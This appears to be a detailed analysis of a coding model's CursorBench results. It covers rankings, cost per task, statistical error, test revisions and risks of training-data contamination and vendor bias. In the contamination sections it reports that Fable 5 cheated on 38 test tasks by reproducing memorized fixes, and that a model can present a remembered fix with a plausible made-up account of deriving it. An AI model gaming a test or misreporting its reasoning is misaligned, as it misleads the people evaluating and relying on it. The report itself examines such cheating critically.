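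If Grok 4.6 did stop too early, Grok 4.7's 88 steps look like a correction. Grok 4.7 works for longer and scores better, as SpaceXAI says it trained the model to do.

Another possible explanation is that the old tasks suited Grok. Cursor had disclosed that Grok 4.5's training data accidentally included a copy of Cursor's own code, which gave that model an advantage of unknown size. Cursor said it had removed the data for later models. A third possible explanation is chance. The top three models on version 3.2 were within 0.8 points of each other, so Grok 4.6 may have come first partly by luck, but chance alone is unlikely to explain a 6-point swing against Opus 5.

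### The ranking after the launch

Grok 4.7 was in the top three for at most two weeks. By 5 October, Cursor's list included Opus 5.5 at 57.8% and Sonnet 5.5 at 55.5%, which left Grok 4.7 fifth at best. On 22 October, it was eighth of the 18 models listed.

By 8 November it was ninth of 19. Its 46.3% was in row 20 of 81, because Cursor gives each effort level its own row and several models were ahead of Grok 4.7 at more than one setting. Opus 5.5, for instance, had four rows above it. Besides Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the models ahead were:

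| Model | Developer | Setting | Score | Tokens per task | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 57.8% | 218,363 | 185 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 55.5% | 271,920 | 170 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | High | 52.9% | 109,500 | 118 |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | Max | 50.4% | 49,692 | 114 |
| Haiku 5.5 | Anthropic | Max | 48.4% | 325,934 | 163 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | DeepSeek | Max | 47.7% | 537,047 | 187 |

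DeepSeek's model scored 1.4 points higher than Grok 4.7 but wrote more than seven times as many tokens. Muse Wonder scored 4.1 points higher than Grok 4.7 with 29% fewer tokens, although it took more steps.

Anthropic's new models improved much more on CursorBench 4.0 than Grok did between versions, and they used fewer tokens than their predecessors. At High effort, Opus 5.5 scored 11.3 points more than Opus 5 with 14% fewer tokens and 21% fewer steps. Sonnet 5.5 at High scored 17 points more than Sonnet 5 with 39% fewer tokens and less than half the steps. Grok 4.7 at High gained 3.5 points over Grok 4.6 with 36% more tokens.

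Among current models, Opus 5.5 at Medium scored 52.5% and Grok 4.7 at Medium scored 41.6%, although they wrote about the same number of tokens per task (37,954 for Opus).

In the week after 8 November, LLMReference recorded three more models that scored higher than Grok 4.7: Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 60.4% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 57.8%, and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 60.0%. Adding them to the 19 models already listed would put Grok 4.7 twelfth of 22. In less than two months, the top score on CursorBench 4.0 had risen from 51.8% to 60.4%, and Grok 4.7's gap to first place had grown from 5.5 points to 14.1. According to a note in Fable 5.2's documentation, cited by LLMReference, part of that model's score came from improvements to its instructions and harness, so its lead over Fable 5.1 may overstate how much the model itself improved.

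### The missing GPT-6 models

All of these ranks leave out OpenAI's newest models. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 18 days before Grok 4.7, initially for a limited set of organizations. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that OpenAI built the model with its largest training run so far. Cursor's lists of 22 October and 8 November contain no GPT-6 model, and neither does LLMReference's record of 16 November. The list Cursor had online on 1 December, for version 4.1 of the test, still has GPT-5.6 Sol as its strongest OpenAI model. Cursor very likely never published a GPT-6 result, though it could have added one between those dates and then removed it.

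The probable reason is a dispute between OpenAI and Cursor's new owner, SpaceX. In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (28 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it would end its contract with Cursor, proposing 12 November as the date, and would not provide future models in the meantime. It said it could not be confident that SpaceX would follow OpenAI's terms of service, because Musk's companies had broken contracts before. The announcement names Astra as a model whose use OpenAI wanted to control.

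Despite the decision, developers can still use supported OpenAI models in Cursor through their own OpenAI accounts, according to *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), an analysis by the market research firm IDC. Cursor has not explained why it published no GPT-6 result. It may have decided not to test a model that it could not offer to customers directly.

Grok 4.7 therefore ranked third among the models Cursor had tested, and it could have ranked lower among all the leading models of September 2026. It led GPT-5.6 Sol, which Cursor had already listed in July, by 4.6 points. A score 4.7 points above Sol's would have been enough for GPT-6 Astra to push Grok 4.7 into fourth place.

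## Score against cost per task

SpaceXAI's price-performance claim was correct for the five models in its chart. Grok 4.7 at Extra High effort scored 46.3% for an average of $6.01 per task, and every result in the chart with a higher score cost more. The claim was also correct against the other models Cursor had listed by 10 September, but only for two of Grok 4.7's four effort levels. It stopped being true the day after the launch, when Anthropic released Opus 5.5, which scored 52.5% at Medium effort for $2.91 per task.

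### The exact definition

One result dominates another if it scores higher and costs no more, or if it costs less and scores at least as high. The price-performance frontier, which economists call a Pareto frontier, consists of the results that no other result dominates. Princeton University's leaderboard for AI agents also uses the economists' term. For example, its page *Claude Sonnet 4 (May 2025)* shows whether each of that model's results is on the Pareto frontier of accuracy and cost.

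The definition applies to individual results, so a model with four effort levels has four results that could each be on the frontier. Epoch AI similarly lists each level as a separate entry because each one trades score against cost and waiting time. SpaceXAI did not say which of Grok 4.7's settings it meant.

The definition of dominance also ignores how large a difference is. Grok 4.7 at Medium scored 41.6% for $3.49, and Grok 4.6 at Medium scored 36.1% for $3.48. Almost anyone would prefer the first result, but it does not dominate the second because it costs one cent more.

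### The five models in SpaceXAI's chart

Cursor lists these costs and scores for the five models:

| Effort level | Grok 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | Opus 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | $1.58, 33.1% | $5.44, 45.1% | $4.87, 40.7% | $0.87, 24.6% | $1.39, 24.1% |
| Medium | $3.49, 41.6% | $7.05, 46.8% | $6.94, 43.3% | $1.77, 31.1% | $2.31, 28.0% |
| High | $4.69, 43.9% | $9.08, 49.2% | $9.00, 44.7% | $2.85, 35.7% | $3.48, 30.8% |
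| Extra High | $6.01, 46.3% | $13.01, 51.6% | $11.43, 46.1% | $4.40, 37.7% | $4.55, 32.0% |
| Max | none | $17.28, 51.8% | $11.95, 46.6% | $8.23, 41.7% | $7.17, 34.1% |

LLMReference had recorded the same figures for the four rivals by 10 September, so later price changes don't affect the comparison.

To dominate Grok 4.7 at Extra High, a rival would need a score of at least 46.3% at a cost of at most $6.01:

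- Fable 5.1 is cheap enough only at Low, where its score of 45.1% falls 1.2 points short. At Medium it scores 46.8%, but it costs $7.05.
- Opus 5 scores high enough only at Max, where it costs $11.95, almost twice as much as Grok 4.7.
- GPT-5.6 Sol never scores high enough. Its best result is 41.7%, for $8.23.
- Sonnet 5 doesn't either. Its best result is 34.1%, for $7.17.

Grok 4.7 at Extra High is therefore on the frontier. By the same check, its other three settings are too, along with all five Fable 5.1 settings and two of GPT-5.6 Sol's (Low and High). No Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 results are on the frontier.

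At around $6 per task, however, Grok 4.7 scores only slightly higher than Fable 5.1. A customer who used Fable 5.1 at Low for about two-thirds of tasks and at Medium for the rest would also pay about $6.01 per task, and could expect a score of about 45.7%. That is 0.6 points below Grok 4.7, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Grok 4.7 had a clearer advantage below $5.44, the cost of Fable 5.1's cheapest setting. At High, it scored 3.2 points more than Opus 5 at Low and cost 18 cents less. At Medium, it scored 3.9 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol at Extra High and cost 91 cents less.

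Above $6 per task, a higher score is expensive. If the score is the share of tasks completed, switching from Grok 4.7 at Extra High to Fable 5.1 at High would add 2.9 completed tasks and $307 in cost for every 100 tasks attempted, or about $106 per additional completed task. Switching to Fable 5.1 at Max would add 5.5 completed tasks and $1,127, or about $205 each. Either switch could be worth the money if a programmer would need several hours to finish a failed task by hand.

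### Models the chart left out

By 10 September, Cursor had also listed results for six models that are not in SpaceXAI's chart: Grok 4.6, GPT-5.6 Terra, GPT-5.6 Luna, Muse Spark 1.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Composer 2.5. With two of them included, Grok 4.7's cheaper settings are no longer on the frontier.

GPT-5.6 Luna at Max scored higher than Grok 4.7 at Low (35.9% against 33.1%) and cost less per task ($1.03 against $1.58). Luna at Extra High cost $0.44 per task and scored within 0.1 points of Grok at Low.

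Muse Spark 1.3 at Max scored 41.6% at $2.64 per task, the same published score as Grok 4.7 at Medium for 24% less. Cursor rounds scores to one decimal place and lists Grok one row higher, so Grok may be ahead by a few hundredths of a point. Muse Spark would then not strictly dominate Grok, but a customer would have no practical reason to pay the extra 85 cents per task.

None of the six models scored above 41.6%, so Grok 4.7 stayed on the frontier at High and Extra High. SpaceXAI's claim still holds in the wider comparison, but Grok 4.7 was a worse choice for customers with small budgets than the chart suggested.

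GPT-6 Astra has no CursorBench result, so it can't be placed on the chart. Meta's Muse Wonder at Max, which scored 50.4% for $5.25 per task, dominates Grok 4.7 at Extra High. If Muse Wonder was on Cursor's list at the launch, SpaceXAI's claim was false for the full list from the start.

### How long the claim held

Anthropic released Opus 5.5 on 22 September, one day after Grok 4.7. The company called the model its most powerful to date, according to *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5* (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, beating Fable 5.1 on key agentic benchmarks* (Franzen, 2026) listed CursorBench 4.0 that day among the tests on which the new model did especially well.

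Opus 5.5 at Medium beat Grok 4.7's three higher settings on both score and cost. It scored 6.2 points more than Grok 4.7 at Extra High for less than half the cost. Opus 5.5 at Low scored 43.7% for $1.17 per task, beating Grok 4.7 at Low on both measures, with a score more than 10 points higher. As a result, no Grok 4.7 setting was on the frontier of score against cost.

The claim therefore held for one day, counting until a better model went on sale. It may have held for longer on Cursor's public list. LLMReference recorded Opus 5.5 there on 5 October, but only at Max effort, which cost $13.43 and so does not dominate any Grok result. The Medium result appears in Cursor's list of 22 October. Cursor probably added all the effort levels at the same time, in which case the claim was out of date on the list within two weeks of the launch.

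Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) states that the model costs 40% less to run than Opus 5. On CursorBench, Opus 5.5 cost 56% less than Opus 5 at the High setting, but 12% more at Max.

Anthropic describes Opus 5.5 as the first model in its 5.5 family, so Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 also came out after Grok 4.7. By 8 November, 12 results from six models dominated Grok 4.7 at Extra High. The table shows the cheapest of these results for each model:

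| Model and setting | Score | Cost per task | Cost relative to Grok 4.7 at Extra High |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 Medium | 46.3% | $0.80 | 13% |
| Haiku 5.5 Max | 48.4% | $1.12 | 19% |
| Sonnet 5.5 High | 47.8% | $1.20 | 20% |
| Opus 5.5 Medium | 52.5% | $2.91 | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Argon Low | 50.6% | $4.09 | 68% |
| Muse Wonder Extra High | 48.2% | $4.24 | 71% |

DeepSeek's model matched Grok 4.7's score for less than a seventh of the cost. But it took 189 steps and wrote 398,255 tokens per task, so a customer might wait much longer for the result.

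Even Opus 5.5 at Medium was off the frontier by 22 October. Sonnet 5.5 at Extra High scored 53.1% at $2.81 per task. This was after a price change that cut Sonnet's cost at Max from $9.67 to $7.05, with no change in tokens or steps. If its cost at Extra High fell by the same proportion, it was about $3.85 before the change, and Opus 5.5 at Medium was on the frontier until then.

### Where the money goes

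Opus 5.5 costs twice as much as Grok 4.7 for input tokens and more than three times as much for output tokens. It still cost less to run on the test, because most of a task's cost comes from rereading text, and Opus 5.5 has a lower price for rereading.

If Cursor's token column counts only output, then output accounts for only 42 cents of Grok 4.7's $6.01 per task at the standard rates. Heloir Yan gives another reason to think it does: an earlier Cursor chart plotted scores against "completion tokens", the tokens a model writes. Under SpaceXAI's price list, *Key Information*, all rates double once a prompt reaches 200,000 tokens, so the output could have cost up to 84 cents.

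Reading therefore made up between 86% and 93% of the bill. The higher figure applies if no prompt reached 200,000 tokens.

The same price list gives $0.50 per million for cached input, a quarter of the ordinary input price. Cursor doesn't publish the share of input that came from the cache, but the possible range is fairly narrow. At the standard rates, the remaining $5.59 would pay for these amounts of reading:

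| Share of input from the cache | Input tokens per task | Input tokens per step |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.8 million | 32,000 |
| 90% | 8.6 million | 98,000 |
| All | 11.2 million | 127,000 |

Grok 4.7 therefore used at least 40 input tokens for each output token. The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* reports that input also makes up most of the token use in Cursor's customer data and is customers' main token cost, although each input token is cheaper than an output token. Those customers use about ten input tokens per output token, a much lower ratio than on CursorBench, perhaps because their tasks are shorter or because the figure leaves out cached text.

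The prices that SpaceXAI advertised do not include the one for cached input. The table compares Grok 4.7 with Opus 5.5 on all three token prices, using the rates Franzen gives for Opus 5.5:

| Item | Grok 4.7 Extra High | Opus 5.5 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Input price per million tokens | $2.00 | $4.00 |
| Cached input price per million tokens | $0.50 | $0.20 |
| Output price per million tokens | $6.00 | $20.00 |
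| Steps per task | 88 | 54 |
| Tokens written per task | 70,141 | 37,954 |
| Cost of writing | $0.42 | $0.76 |
| Cost of reading, including the cache | $5.59 | $2.15 |
| Total cost per task | $6.01 | $2.91 |

Opus 5.5's output cost more than Grok 4.7's, despite having about half as many tokens, but its savings on input were much larger. It took fewer steps, so it reread the transcript less often, and each cached token cost 60% less. If 90% of Grok 4.7's input came from the cache, a price of $0.20 per million cached tokens would have lowered its cost per task by about $2.30, to roughly $3.70.

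SpaceXAI has raised its price for cached input since Grok 4.5, from $0.30 to $0.50 per million tokens, while its advertised prices have stayed the same. Cached input costs the same with Grok 4.7 and Opus 5, although Opus 5's ordinary input price is two and a half times as high.

Reading costs also explain how Grok 4.7 took 57% more steps than Grok 4.6 at Extra High for about the same money ($6.01 and $6.10). Both models have the same token prices, but reading cost about 6.4 cents per step for Grok 4.7 and about 10.4 cents for Grok 4.6. Either Grok 4.7 kept less text in its context, or more of the text came from the cache. Better context management would fit SpaceXAI's description of the model. But on version 4.1 of the test, Grok 4.7's cost rose to $10.19 while Grok 4.6's fell, so the saving may have had more to do with caching.

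### "Half the price of comparable models"

Since SpaceXAI left the "comparable models" unnamed, one reasonable test is to match Grok 4.7 with rivals that had similar scores on CursorBench 4.0 at the time of the launch:

| Grok 4.7 setting | Rival with a similar score | Grok 4.7's cost | Rival's cost | Grok 4.7's cost relative to the rival's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra High, 46.3% | Opus 5 Max, 46.6% | $6.01 | $11.95 | 50% |
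| Extra High, 46.3% | Fable 5.1 Medium, 46.8% | $6.01 | $7.05 | 85% |
| Extra High, 46.3% | Fable 5.1 Low, 45.1% | $6.01 | $5.44 | 110% |
| Medium, 41.6% | GPT-5.6 Sol Max, 41.7% | $3.49 | $8.23 | 42% |
| Medium, 41.6% | Muse Spark 1.3 Max, 41.6% | $3.49 | $2.64 | 132% |

"Half the price" is accurate for Opus 5 and slightly understates the saving over GPT-5.6 Sol. It is wrong for Fable 5.1, which at Low or Medium can score about 46% for roughly the same cost as Grok 4.7, despite having by far the highest token prices in SpaceXAI's table. SpaceXAI listed Fable 5.1 only at Max, where it costs $17.28 per task, nearly three times as much as Grok 4.7.

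The fast variant of Grok 4.7 costs twice as much per token as the standard one, so a task at Extra High would cost about $12. Fable 5.1 at High costs $9.08 per task and scores 2.9 points higher. The fast variant therefore makes sense only for customers who will pay for speed.

Deutscher reported an average cost of $4.69 per task for Grok 4.7 without giving the effort level. That is the cost at High, where the model scored 43.9%. The 46.3% in SpaceXAI's table is the score at Extra High, which costs $6.01 per task, or 28% more. Combining the article's $4.69 with the announcement's 46.3% would give a result that Grok 4.7 never achieved and that would dominate Fable 5.1 at Low.

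Deutscher pointed out that SpaceXAI had tested the rivals in versions that favored quality over cost. The choice of version affects which model is cheaper. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $8.23 per task at Max, well above Grok 4.7's $4.69. At Extra High, it costs $4.40, less than Grok 4.7, but scores 6.2 points lower.

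## How far the scores can be trusted

The CursorBench scores are good enough to show that Grok 4.7 probably improved on Grok 4.6 at Medium effort and above, but not to rank it against Opus 5. The cost figures are less reliable. When Cursor revised the test in November, Grok 4.7's average cost at Extra High rose from $6.01 to $10.19 per task. SpaceX owns both Grok's developer and the company that runs the test. The published results show no sign of a large bias toward Grok, but even a small one could have changed some of the launch claims.

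### How much could be chance

Cursor warns that small differences may not be meaningful, without saying how small. The standard error gives a rough answer. It measures how far a score would typically move if Cursor used a different set of tasks of the same kind. If each task is either solved or not, the formula is:

√(p(1 − p) / n)

Here p is the share of tasks solved, which is 0.463 for Grok 4.7, and n is the number of tasks. The standard error would be about 5.0 percentage points with 100 tasks and about 2.5 with 400. A range of two standard errors on either side of the score covers the true value about 95% of the time. That range would be 36% to 56% with 100 tasks and 41% to 51% with 400.

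Both task counts are assumptions, because Cursor doesn't publish the real number. Some other companies do publish margins of error. For example, Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* gives Gemini 3.5 Flash's score on one agent test as 49.6% ± 3.9%.

The true standard error on CursorBench is probably somewhat smaller than the formula gives. Cursor runs each task several times, which averages out luck in single attempts but not luck in the choice of tasks. Suppose a model always solves half of 100 tasks and never solves the other half. Repeated runs would leave the standard error at 5.0 points. If the model had a 50% chance of solving each task, ten runs of each would cut the error to 1.6 points. Real tests fall between these cases.

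Partial grading would require a different formula for the error, based on how widely the grades vary. It would again be smaller, because grades such as 40% and 60% are closer to the average than 0% and 100%.

Comparisons between models are more precise because every model attempts the same tasks. An unusually hard set lowers all their scores, so much of the error cancels out. The standard error of the gap between two models is roughly √(d/n), where d is the share of tasks that only one of them solves and n is the number of tasks. Cursor doesn't publish d either. If d were 20%, the error would be 4.5 points with 100 tasks and 2.2 with 400, compared with 7.0 and 3.5 if the models had taken separate sets.

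The table applies these figures to the gaps on version 4.0, with each model at its best setting. Researchers usually want a gap of about two standard errors before they rule out chance.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Standard errors, 100 tasks | Standard errors, 400 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 over Grok 4.7 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Grok 4.7 over GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.6 | 1.0 | 2.1 |
| Grok 4.7 over Grok 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.1 | 2.2 |
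| Fable 5.1 over Grok 4.7 | 5.5 | 1.2 | 2.5 |

The 0.3-point gap with Opus 5 is too small to show which model is better. On the same assumptions, Cursor would need nearly 90,000 tasks for a gap of that size to reach two standard errors.

The lead over Grok 4.6 is borderline as a single comparison, but it also appears at High and Medium effort. On CursorBench 4.1, Grok 4.7 also leads, by 4.3 points at Extra High, 4.7 at High and 3.6 at Medium. These comparisons probably share most of their tasks, so they are not independent, but they make it unlikely that the lead came from a lucky run. At Low, Grok 4.7 is slightly behind on both versions of the benchmark.

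Chance also affects the price-performance claim. On version 4.0, Fable 5.1 at Low cost 57 cents less per task than Grok 4.7 at Extra High and scored 1.2 points lower. With 400 tasks, that score gap is about half a standard error. If a rerun had reversed the order of the scores, Fable 5.1 would have been cheaper and better, and Grok 4.7 at Extra High would not have been on the frontier. The claim was much safer at High effort, where no rival in SpaceXAI's chart came within 6 points of Grok 4.7 at the same or lower cost.

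Some of the results look like noise. In LLMReference's record of version 4.0, Anthropic's Fable 5.2 scored 56.9% at High and 56.3% at Extra High, although it wrote 62% more tokens at Extra High. On version 4.1, Extra High scored 2.3 points higher than High, as expected.

### What changed in version 4.1

LLMReference listed version 4.0 as current on 16 November and, by 23 November, as superseded, so Cursor introduced 4.1 between those dates. Cursor's changelog lists two changes: modified instruction-following problems and a longer time limit for the agents. It omits how many problems changed, what was wrong with them and how long the new limit is.

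Terminal-Bench, a public test of command-line work, has fuller documentation of its revisions. For Terminal-Bench 4.0, the maintainers removed eight tasks and explained why: two were too easy, two triggered refusals, two had public solutions, and two had quality or compatibility problems. They also fixed 19 tasks and recorded the changes to each. Readers can therefore judge whether a new score reflects the model or the revision, which is much harder with CursorBench.

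The two Grok models changed as follows:

| Model and setting | Score, 4.0 | Score, 4.1 | Cost per task, 4.0 | Cost per task, 4.1 | Steps, 4.0 | Steps, 4.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 Extra High | 46.3% | 48.6% | $6.01 | $10.19 | 88 | 110 |
| Grok 4.7 High | 43.9% | 46.0% | $4.69 | $6.88 | 71 | 84 |
| Grok 4.7 Medium | 41.6% | 42.5% | $3.49 | $5.52 | 60 | 70 |
| Grok 4.7 Low | 33.1% | 31.5% | $1.58 | $2.73 | 40 | 42 |
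| Grok 4.6 Extra High | 41.4% | 44.3% | $6.10 | $5.26 | 56 | 62 |
| Grok 4.6 High | 40.4% | 41.3% | $5.20 | $4.28 | 48 | 52 |
| Grok 4.6 Medium | 36.1% | 38.9% | $3.48 | $2.59 | 40 | 40 |
| Grok 4.6 Low | 33.4% | 33.1% | $2.25 | $1.76 | 32 | 33 |

The longer time limit probably explains much of the rise in Grok 4.7's score. Its steps and score both rose more when it reasoned more, as one would expect if the old limit had cut off some of its longest runs. Time limits also lowered Fable 5's score when Endor Labs, a software security company, tested it on 200 coding tasks. Endor Labs found that the model's long reasoning caused a record number of timeouts.

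The modified problems may have lowered scores. All eight models with Low-effort results on both of Cursor's lists scored lower on 4.1, by 2 points on average. Runs at Low are short, so few would have needed the extra time. At their highest settings, five of the eight models scored higher on 4.1.

The revision from 4.0 to 4.1 was fairly small, but it moved the 37 results on both lists by an average of 2.1 points up or down. Scores from the two versions shouldn't be mixed, and a gap of one or two points on either version is too small to rely on.

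### Why the cost rose

The time limit can't explain all of the increase in Grok 4.7's cost. At Low effort, the model wrote 8% fewer tokens than on version 4.0 and took only two more steps, but its cost per task rose by 73%. Almost all of that cost is for reading text. Either Grok 4.7 had more text in its context at each step, or less of the text came from the cache, where it costs a quarter of the normal price. At Low effort, a fall in the cached share from 90% to 60% would be enough to explain the increase.

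If caching was the cause, the change is weak evidence of how efficiently the model works, because the cached share also depends on how the provider and the harness handle repeated text. Cursor's changelog lists no change in Grok's prices. Other models' costs also changed. The cost of Gemini 4 Argon at High rose from $4.57 to $9.14 per task with the same number of steps, while Opus 5.5 at Max became 12% cheaper.

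Grok 4.6 became cheaper at every setting, which reversed part of its comparison with Grok 4.7. On version 4.0, Grok 4.7 at Medium had slightly outscored Grok 4.6 at Extra High for 43% less money. On 4.1, Grok 4.6 at Extra High scored 44.3% for $5.26, while Grok 4.7 at Medium scored 42.5% for $5.52. Grok 4.6 at Medium also beat Grok 4.7 at Low on both score and cost. Grok 4.7 at Extra High still has the highest score of any Grok model, but on these figures the last 4.3 points nearly double the cost.

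SpaceXAI's price-performance claim left little room for error in the measured cost. If Grok 4.7 at Extra High had cost 17% more per task than Cursor measured in September, it would have matched the $7.05 cost of Fable 5.1 at Medium, which scored half a point higher. Grok's measured cost rose 70% between versions of the test. Applying the new cost to the old test would be wrong, because some of it paid for longer runs that improved the score. But the September result clearly depended on testing conditions that Cursor changed within about two months.

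Cursor's list for 4.1 no longer includes Fable 5.1, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5, so most of the launch comparison can't be repeated. On 1 December, Grok 4.7 at Extra High ranked 22nd of 53 results, or eighth of 12 counting each model once. Of the 21 results above it, 16 also cost less, including Opus 5.5 at Medium, which scored 50.0% for $2.85. Haiku 5.5 at Max scored 48.4%, almost the same as Grok 4.7, for $1.14.

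### Training data close to the test

Cursor, whose work supplies the test, trained Grok 4.7 together with SpaceXAI. Other sites that show the score don't check it separately. Epoch AI copies its figures from Cursor's leaderboard, and LLMReference labels the results "not independently reproducible".

The most direct risk is contamination, where a model's training data includes the test's tasks, their answers or closely related material. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* claimed in March that CursorBench was "completely avoiding train-set contamination", because its tasks came from Cursor's own sessions instead of public projects. Four months later, Cursor disclosed in a footnote to *Introducing Grok 4.5* that an earlier copy of its codebase had accidentally gone into that model's training data, which showed that private data could leak too.

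A copy of the codebase could help a model even if it doesn't contain the engineers' answers to the test tasks. A model trained on the code may be able to locate a function or identify how two services connect without searching, while other models have to search. Cursor left CursorBench out of the Grok 4.5 launch and later listed the results with a warning. On version 3.2, Grok 4.5 and Opus 5 both scored 66.7% at High effort, but Grok 4.5 cost $1.51 per task and Opus 5 cost $3.91. Those figures don't show how much the leaked code contributed to Grok 4.5's results.

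Cursor said it had removed the code for future models, which should include Grok 4.7, but nobody outside the two companies can verify this. Even without the code, Grok 4.7 may still have a milder advantage. Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens of Cursor data about how people and agents work with code. If Grok 4.7 learned from similar data, it had practice with the kind of short, incomplete requests that CursorBench uses. That practice benefits Cursor's customers, who write such requests too. It makes the score misleading only as a measure of general coding ability.

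Developers can also fit a model to a test without training on it. While training Composer 2, Cursor tracked the model's performance on CursorBench tasks. It also chose the base model partly by how well candidates predicted Cursor's internal code. If a team keeps the training choices that raise a particular score, some of those choices will help on that test more than elsewhere. Cursor hasn't said whether it used CursorBench this way for Grok 4.7, but that would be a normal way for a developer to use its own test.

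Leaked answers are a worse problem on public tests, where they affect all developers. Endor Labs confirmed that Fable 5 cheated on 38 of the company's 200 tasks, almost always by reproducing a fix memorized from its training data. Making a test private helps keep its answers out of outside developers' training data. But any remaining leak on CursorBench is most likely to help the models that Cursor trains.

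### Cursor's check of Fable 5

Cursor has checked for cheating at least once, in a rival's model. Fable 5's score of 72.9% on an earlier version of CursorBench made the team suspicious. "Either the model's very smart, or the model is cheating," Nate Schmidt says in Anthropic's article. The team read the records of the model's reasoning and actions on some of the hardest tasks. Schmidt reports that the model was solving problems no other model had solved, and the team accepted the score.

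Reading the traces for cheating was sensible, but the article, which promotes Fable 5, omits how many traces the team read and what would have counted as cheating. Reading traces works well for catching an agent that looks up the answer in a file or online. It is less reliable for catching memorized answers, since a model can write a remembered fix along with a plausible explanation of how it worked out the fix.

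Neither company's launch page describes a similar check for Grok 4.7. A score of 46.3%, in the middle of a group of strong models, would not have raised the same suspicion, but the Grok 4.5 leak was a separate reason to check.

### Whether the harness favors Grok

Cursor runs every model in its own harness, which may suit some models better than others. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* provides some evidence from two public tests. It lists nine cases in which Cursor ran a rival's model in its harness and the model's developer had also published a score. Cursor's score was lower in eight of them, and the average difference over all nine was 4.6 points. The largest difference was on Terminal-Bench, where OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex scored 64.8% in Cursor's harness and 77.3% in OpenAI's own results.

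This doesn't prove that Cursor's harness disadvantages rival models. Developers tend to publish results from settings that suit their models, and OpenAI's safety filters blocked a few Terminal-Bench tasks, which Cursor counted as failures. But Cursor trained Composer 2, unlike the other models, in the harness it used for testing.

An outside test of the next Composer model, Composer 2.5, showed a similar pattern. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, Composer 2.5 did better than Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 when all three ran in Cursor's command-line tool. Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 did better than Composer 2.5 when they ran at high effort in their own developers' harnesses. A model's lead in Cursor can therefore disappear when its competitors use the software built for them.

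Endor Labs, however, got better results from Fable 5 when it repeated its test in Cursor's harness instead of Claude Code, Anthropic's own harness. On the same 200 tasks, the share with working code rose from 59.8% to 72.6% (Compagna 2026, *Claude Fable 5, take two*). With 200 tasks, a 12.8-point gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Fewer timeouts may explain part of it, but the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that Cursor's harness generally holds back Anthropic's models.

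Cursor also adapts its software to competing models. Anthropic announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). According to LLMReference, the model's system card (its accompanying technical document) says that Cursor measured the scores independently, and the card attributes part of the result to improvements in the prompt and harness. That counts against the idea that Cursor saves its best engineering for Grok.

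The same remark casts doubt on comparisons over time. Cursor's leaderboard shows a version number for the tasks but none for the harness. Grok 4.7's result on version 4.0 dates from September and Fable 5.2's from November, so some of the 13.7 points between their best scores may come from a better harness. Cursor doesn't report how much, or whether Grok 4.7 would have gained from the same changes.

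### What the companies chose to show

SpaceXAI presented accurate numbers favorably by choosing which effort levels to show in its launch table and which models to leave out of its cost chart. Readers can easily correct for these choices because Cursor publishes results for every effort level, including the poor ones. They couldn't do this if a developer reported only its own best run.

Cursor's launch page for Grok 4.7 reprints the version 4.0 table from SpaceXAI's announcement, in which Fable 5.1 has 51.8%, but also reports Grok 4.7's score of 48.6% on version 4.1. A reader who misses the change of version could conclude that Grok 4.7 is 3.2 points behind Fable 5.1. The gap on version 4.0, the only valid comparison, is 5.5 points. The page does state the cost of $10.19 next to the newer score.

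Control over the test could matter more than the choice of numbers. Digital Applied objects that vendors who run their own tests decide which tasks to include, how long an agent may work and which harness it uses, all of which influence the score. Cursor changed the tasks and the allowed working time in version 4.1. Grok's eight results rose by a little over 1 point on average, while the 29 results from other developers' models that appear on both lists fell by about 1.5.

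That difference is only weak evidence of favoritism. More time would help models that work for a long time, and Gemini 4 Argon at High gained 3.6 points, more than either Grok model at any setting. The revision also made Grok 4.7 look much more expensive, which weakened the claim SpaceXAI had emphasized.

### How large a bias could be

Cursor has commercial reasons to be fair, since customers choose models partly from its leaderboard and it still sells access to competitors' models. IDC regards continued access to Anthropic's Claude models as important for softening the loss of OpenAI's. But Cursor is no longer neutral. On the day the sale closed, it said in a statement quoted by tbreak that it would join the SpaceXAI team to "help make Grok the world's most useful AI".

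The strongest evidence against a large bias is that Grok doesn't lead. Models from Anthropic and Google hold the first 21 rows on version 4.1. Cursor also published results on the harder version 4.0 within three weeks of Grok 4.6 taking first place on version 3.2, and Grok 4.6 fell to fifth or lower. A company trying to promote Grok would have had little reason to release a harder version so soon. However, Cursor had said in July, when it disclosed the leak, that it was working on a larger update to the test, and version 4.0 may well have been that update.

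A smaller bias could still exist, because a model can gain a few points unfairly and still trail its rivals. It would affect some launch claims more than others. If Grok 4.7's true score on version 4.0 were 3 points lower, it would still have ranked third among the models LLMReference had recorded by the launch, but a score 5 points lower would have put it in the group around GPT-5.6 Sol. A loss of only 1.2 points would have made the price-performance claim at Extra High false. The claimed improvement over Grok 4.6 would be affected least, because the same two companies made both models and any advantage from Cursor's data or harness probably helped both.

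## How independent evaluators ranked Grok 4.7

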